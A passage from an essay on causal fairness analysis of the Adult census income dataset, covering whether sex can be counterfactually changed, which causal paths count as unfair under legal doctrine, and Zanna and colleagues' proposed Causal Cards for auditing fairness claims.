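If sex has no causes in the assumed graph, each difference in the table is also the total effect of sex. Under a 5-point rule like Zhang, Wu and Wu's, the differences at the two lower thresholds would count as discrimination, but the difference at $80,000 would not. A researcher who compared ratios would instead find the largest disparity at $80,000. The incomes are the same throughout, so these conclusions differ only because of the choice of threshold and measure.

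Ding and colleagues also built new prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey covering every state. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, its accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen. Over time, the fairness measures were more stable than accuracy. These results are a reason to expect causal effects to vary by place as well, although they concern only predictions and group differences. Adult doesn't record the state, so a reference effect computed from it would at best be a national average for 1994. Ding and colleagues don't offer their new datasets as a basis for substantive claims about inequality either.

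Researchers have continued to use Adult, often because others do. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes it as one of three datasets that form a "de facto benchmark", acknowledges that all three have problems, and adds three of the tasks by Ding and colleagues. Robertson and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2025. Zanna and colleagues chose Adult for their 2026 demonstration partly because it omits factors such as inherited wealth and unequal access to education. These omissions suit a paper about the limits of causal claims, but they make Adult less suitable for scoring methods.

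### Can a researcher change only a person's sex?

Tests on Adult change the value of sex or race in a record and use the graph's equations to recalculate everything downstream. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that sex is a social category, and that some of the features these graphs place downstream of it are part of what makes up that category. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that a counterfactual about someone's race or sex has no clear meaning until researchers say what they take race or sex to be.

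The value Wife in Adult's relationship column is a simple example. A wife is by definition a married woman, so being female is part of what the value means, not a cause of it in the way that a degree might cause someone to get a better job. Zuo and colleagues include this column among the variables that sex affects, so their graphs represent part of a definition as a causal mechanism.

Occupation and working hours are harder cases. If being a woman in 1994 consisted partly in facing certain expectations about paid work and housework, those expectations would be part of sex itself, and it would make no sense to change a person's sex while holding the expectations fixed. The noise terms raise a similar difficulty. If a woman works four hours more per week than similar women, her counterfactual record describes a man who works four hours more than similar men. But working long hours may have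 been harder for a mother than for a father, so that man may not be her counterpart in any useful sense.

Defenders of causal fairness have replied in different ways. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, which keeps the causal language but leaves open what those changes are. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, is more dismissive and calls the objection a "zombie". In Silva's summary, critics argue that because race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all, no aspect of race can be a cause.

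That conclusion doesn't follow. The résumé experiments are a good counterexample, because a name is one aspect of race and employers respond to it. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't need such a strong conclusion. They object to arrows from sex to features that partly constitute it, and Silva's short reply doesn't address those arrows.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) accepts that race is socially constructed but still treats it as a cause. It models race as a summary of many more specific attributes and relations, much as temperature summarizes the motion of molecules. Researchers have to state which attributes make up the summary, and others can then challenge their choice. On this account, a résumé experiment measures the effect of race only if

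P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

Here "do" means that an intervention sets the value. The experimenters want to know the left side, but they measure the right side by comparing two résumés that differ only in the name. Whether the two sides are equal depends on what race consists of and whether a name conveys it.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, notes that names signal social class, region and immigration cohort as well as race, and interprets its results as responses to all of these together. There is little evidence that the other signals matter much to human employers. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex. However, they used about 76 first names, with roughly 1,100 applications per name, so each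 name's contact rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and they could have missed small differences.

Researchers applying the abstraction approach to Adult would have to list what sex or race consists of before drawing any arrows. A variable on that list could not also be a mediator. None of the Adult graphs described earlier comes with such a list.

### Which paths are unfair?

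People who agree on every arrow and on the size of each effect can still disagree about discrimination. In the invented model, where A causes X, being a man raises the chance of a high income by 0.10 directly and by 0.06 through managerial jobs. Someone who thinks it is fair for pay to depend on occupation would call only the direct 0.10 unfair, while someone who thinks women had unequal access to managerial jobs would call the full 0.16 unfair.

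The law allows for both views. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss two legal doctrines in the US and the European Union. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which they equate with a direct effect. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group, and in its most extreme form it would forbid effects along every path. Less extreme forms let an employer defend a practice as a business necessity, for example because the job requires a certain skill.

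Plečko and Bareinboim apply this reasoning to the Berkeley admissions data. If women applied to different departments than men, society may be to blame for the incentives behind their choices, but the university may not have discriminated. The causal path from sex through department choice to admission can therefore be acceptable when judging the university but not when judging society.

Nabi and Shpitser, who disallowed every path through marital status in Adult, defend a similar choice in their example of hiring for construction work. They argue that an employer may use a strength test but shouldn't count an applicant's children against her, since women's careers should not suffer because they have to bear children. This is a moral argument, so no estimate of the path's size could confirm or refute it.

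Whether sex affects income through marriage is a factual question, but Adult is a poor source for answering it because the file has eight husbands for every wife. Even a correct estimate could combine very different mechanisms. Employers may pay married men more because they approve of husbands, or married men may work longer hours because their wives do the housework. The path from sex through marital status to income includes both mechanisms, though someone might consider only the first to be discrimination.

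Occupation has the same problem, because women may have chosen different jobs from men, or employers may have refused to hire or promote them. Adult records the job each person held but not how they came to hold it, so a researcher has to allow or forbid the whole path from sex to income through occupation.

Zanna and colleagues distinguish this moral disagreement from uncertainty about hidden causes or the direction of the graph's arrows. Better data could show how many women applied for managerial jobs and what happened to their applications. But if women applied less often because they expected to be refused, people could still disagree about whether an employer who never refused anyone was responsible.

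### Incomes without a decision-maker

The appeals court asked what an employer would have done, but Adult doesn't record any employer's decisions. A person's income depends on investments and on choices by several employers, the person and perhaps a spouse. So even a correct estimate of the effect of sex on income would not identify anyone who had discriminated.

Nabi and Shpitser's decision-makers are hypothetical banks that use the income predictions to find reliable loan applicants. Adult doesn't record who received or repaid a loan. Their analysis of COMPAS is closer to a real case, because a company had scored the defendants with a risk assessment tool that courts used. They didn't have access to the tool, so they fitted a model to its scores. They estimated that a White defendant's odds of being predicted to reoffend would be about 2.1 times as high had he been Black, with the same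 prior convictions. This estimate also depends on an assumed graph and on their approximation of the tool.

The imagined bank also shows why Silva separates predictions from decisions. In the invented model, a woman who doesn't have a managerial job, and whose income the bank doesn't know, has a 10% chance of a high income. If she had been a man, the chance would have been 30%, because she might have had a managerial job and would have been paid more in any job. A counterfactually fair predictor has to give her the same score in both cases, even though she has to repay the loan from the income she actually earns.

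Silva discusses a similar case, in which a business owner is more likely to default because of prejudice in the community. A loan may not help the owner if it leaves them in debt. Silva suggests that governments, charities or banks could share the risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives. Sharing the risk may well be good policy, but a score on Adult can't show who should bear the cost when a loan fails.

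### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues propose the Causal Card for organizations that audit AI systems. It builds on existing formats for documenting datasets and models, but records why someone believes a causal claim about fairness and how easily that claim could change. An analyst fills in the card after the causal analysis, and an institution reviews it before deciding what to do. The institution may approve a system despite doubts about the analysis, but its approval doesn't make the causal claim more certain.

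Each card has six parts. It covers only one claim because the same graph may support one claim well and another badly. The table shows what a card could contain for Zhang, Wu and Wu's finding that the Adult data contain no direct discrimination against women.

| Part of the card | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Context and claim | The direct effect of sex on having an income above $50,000 is below 5 percentage points. No real decision depends on the claim. |
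| Causal graph | One graph, found by the PC algorithm within time tiers set by hand |
| Assumptions and omissions | No hidden common causes, and two values are enough for each variable. The file lacks parents' wealth and leaves out many wives. |
| Stability | A hidden cause of marriage and income could raise the effect above 5 points. |
| Status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Don't conclude that employers treated men and women alike. |

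Zanna and colleagues label the status of a claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, but don't set numerical cutoffs. Their card for Adult covers the PC, GES and FCI graphs and gives the status as "Assumption-sensitive / unresolved", because no complete path from a protected attribute to income appears in all three.

A card can contain only what its author thinks to include. Zanna and colleagues' entry on omissions lists discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education, among other things, but not how people came to be included in the Adult file. This is a serious gap because the file has too few wives, which could affect every path through marital status. Zanna and colleagues say that outsiders should be able to challenge a card's entries. Someone who had compared the numbers of husbands and wives could point out this omission, but that would help only if the institution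 had a process for hearing challenges.

The proposal also has no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. An analyst could make a claim look stable by comparing only similar graphs, or unstable by adding implausible ones. Zanna and colleagues recognize that a company may play down uncertainty when it wants to launch a product, or exaggerate it to delay changes when accused of discrimination.

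Zanna and colleagues haven't tested whether Causal Cards work in practice. They call for studies of whether analysts, auditors and decision-makers understand the cards, and whether the warnings are still included when technical staff pass a finding on to lawyers and managers.
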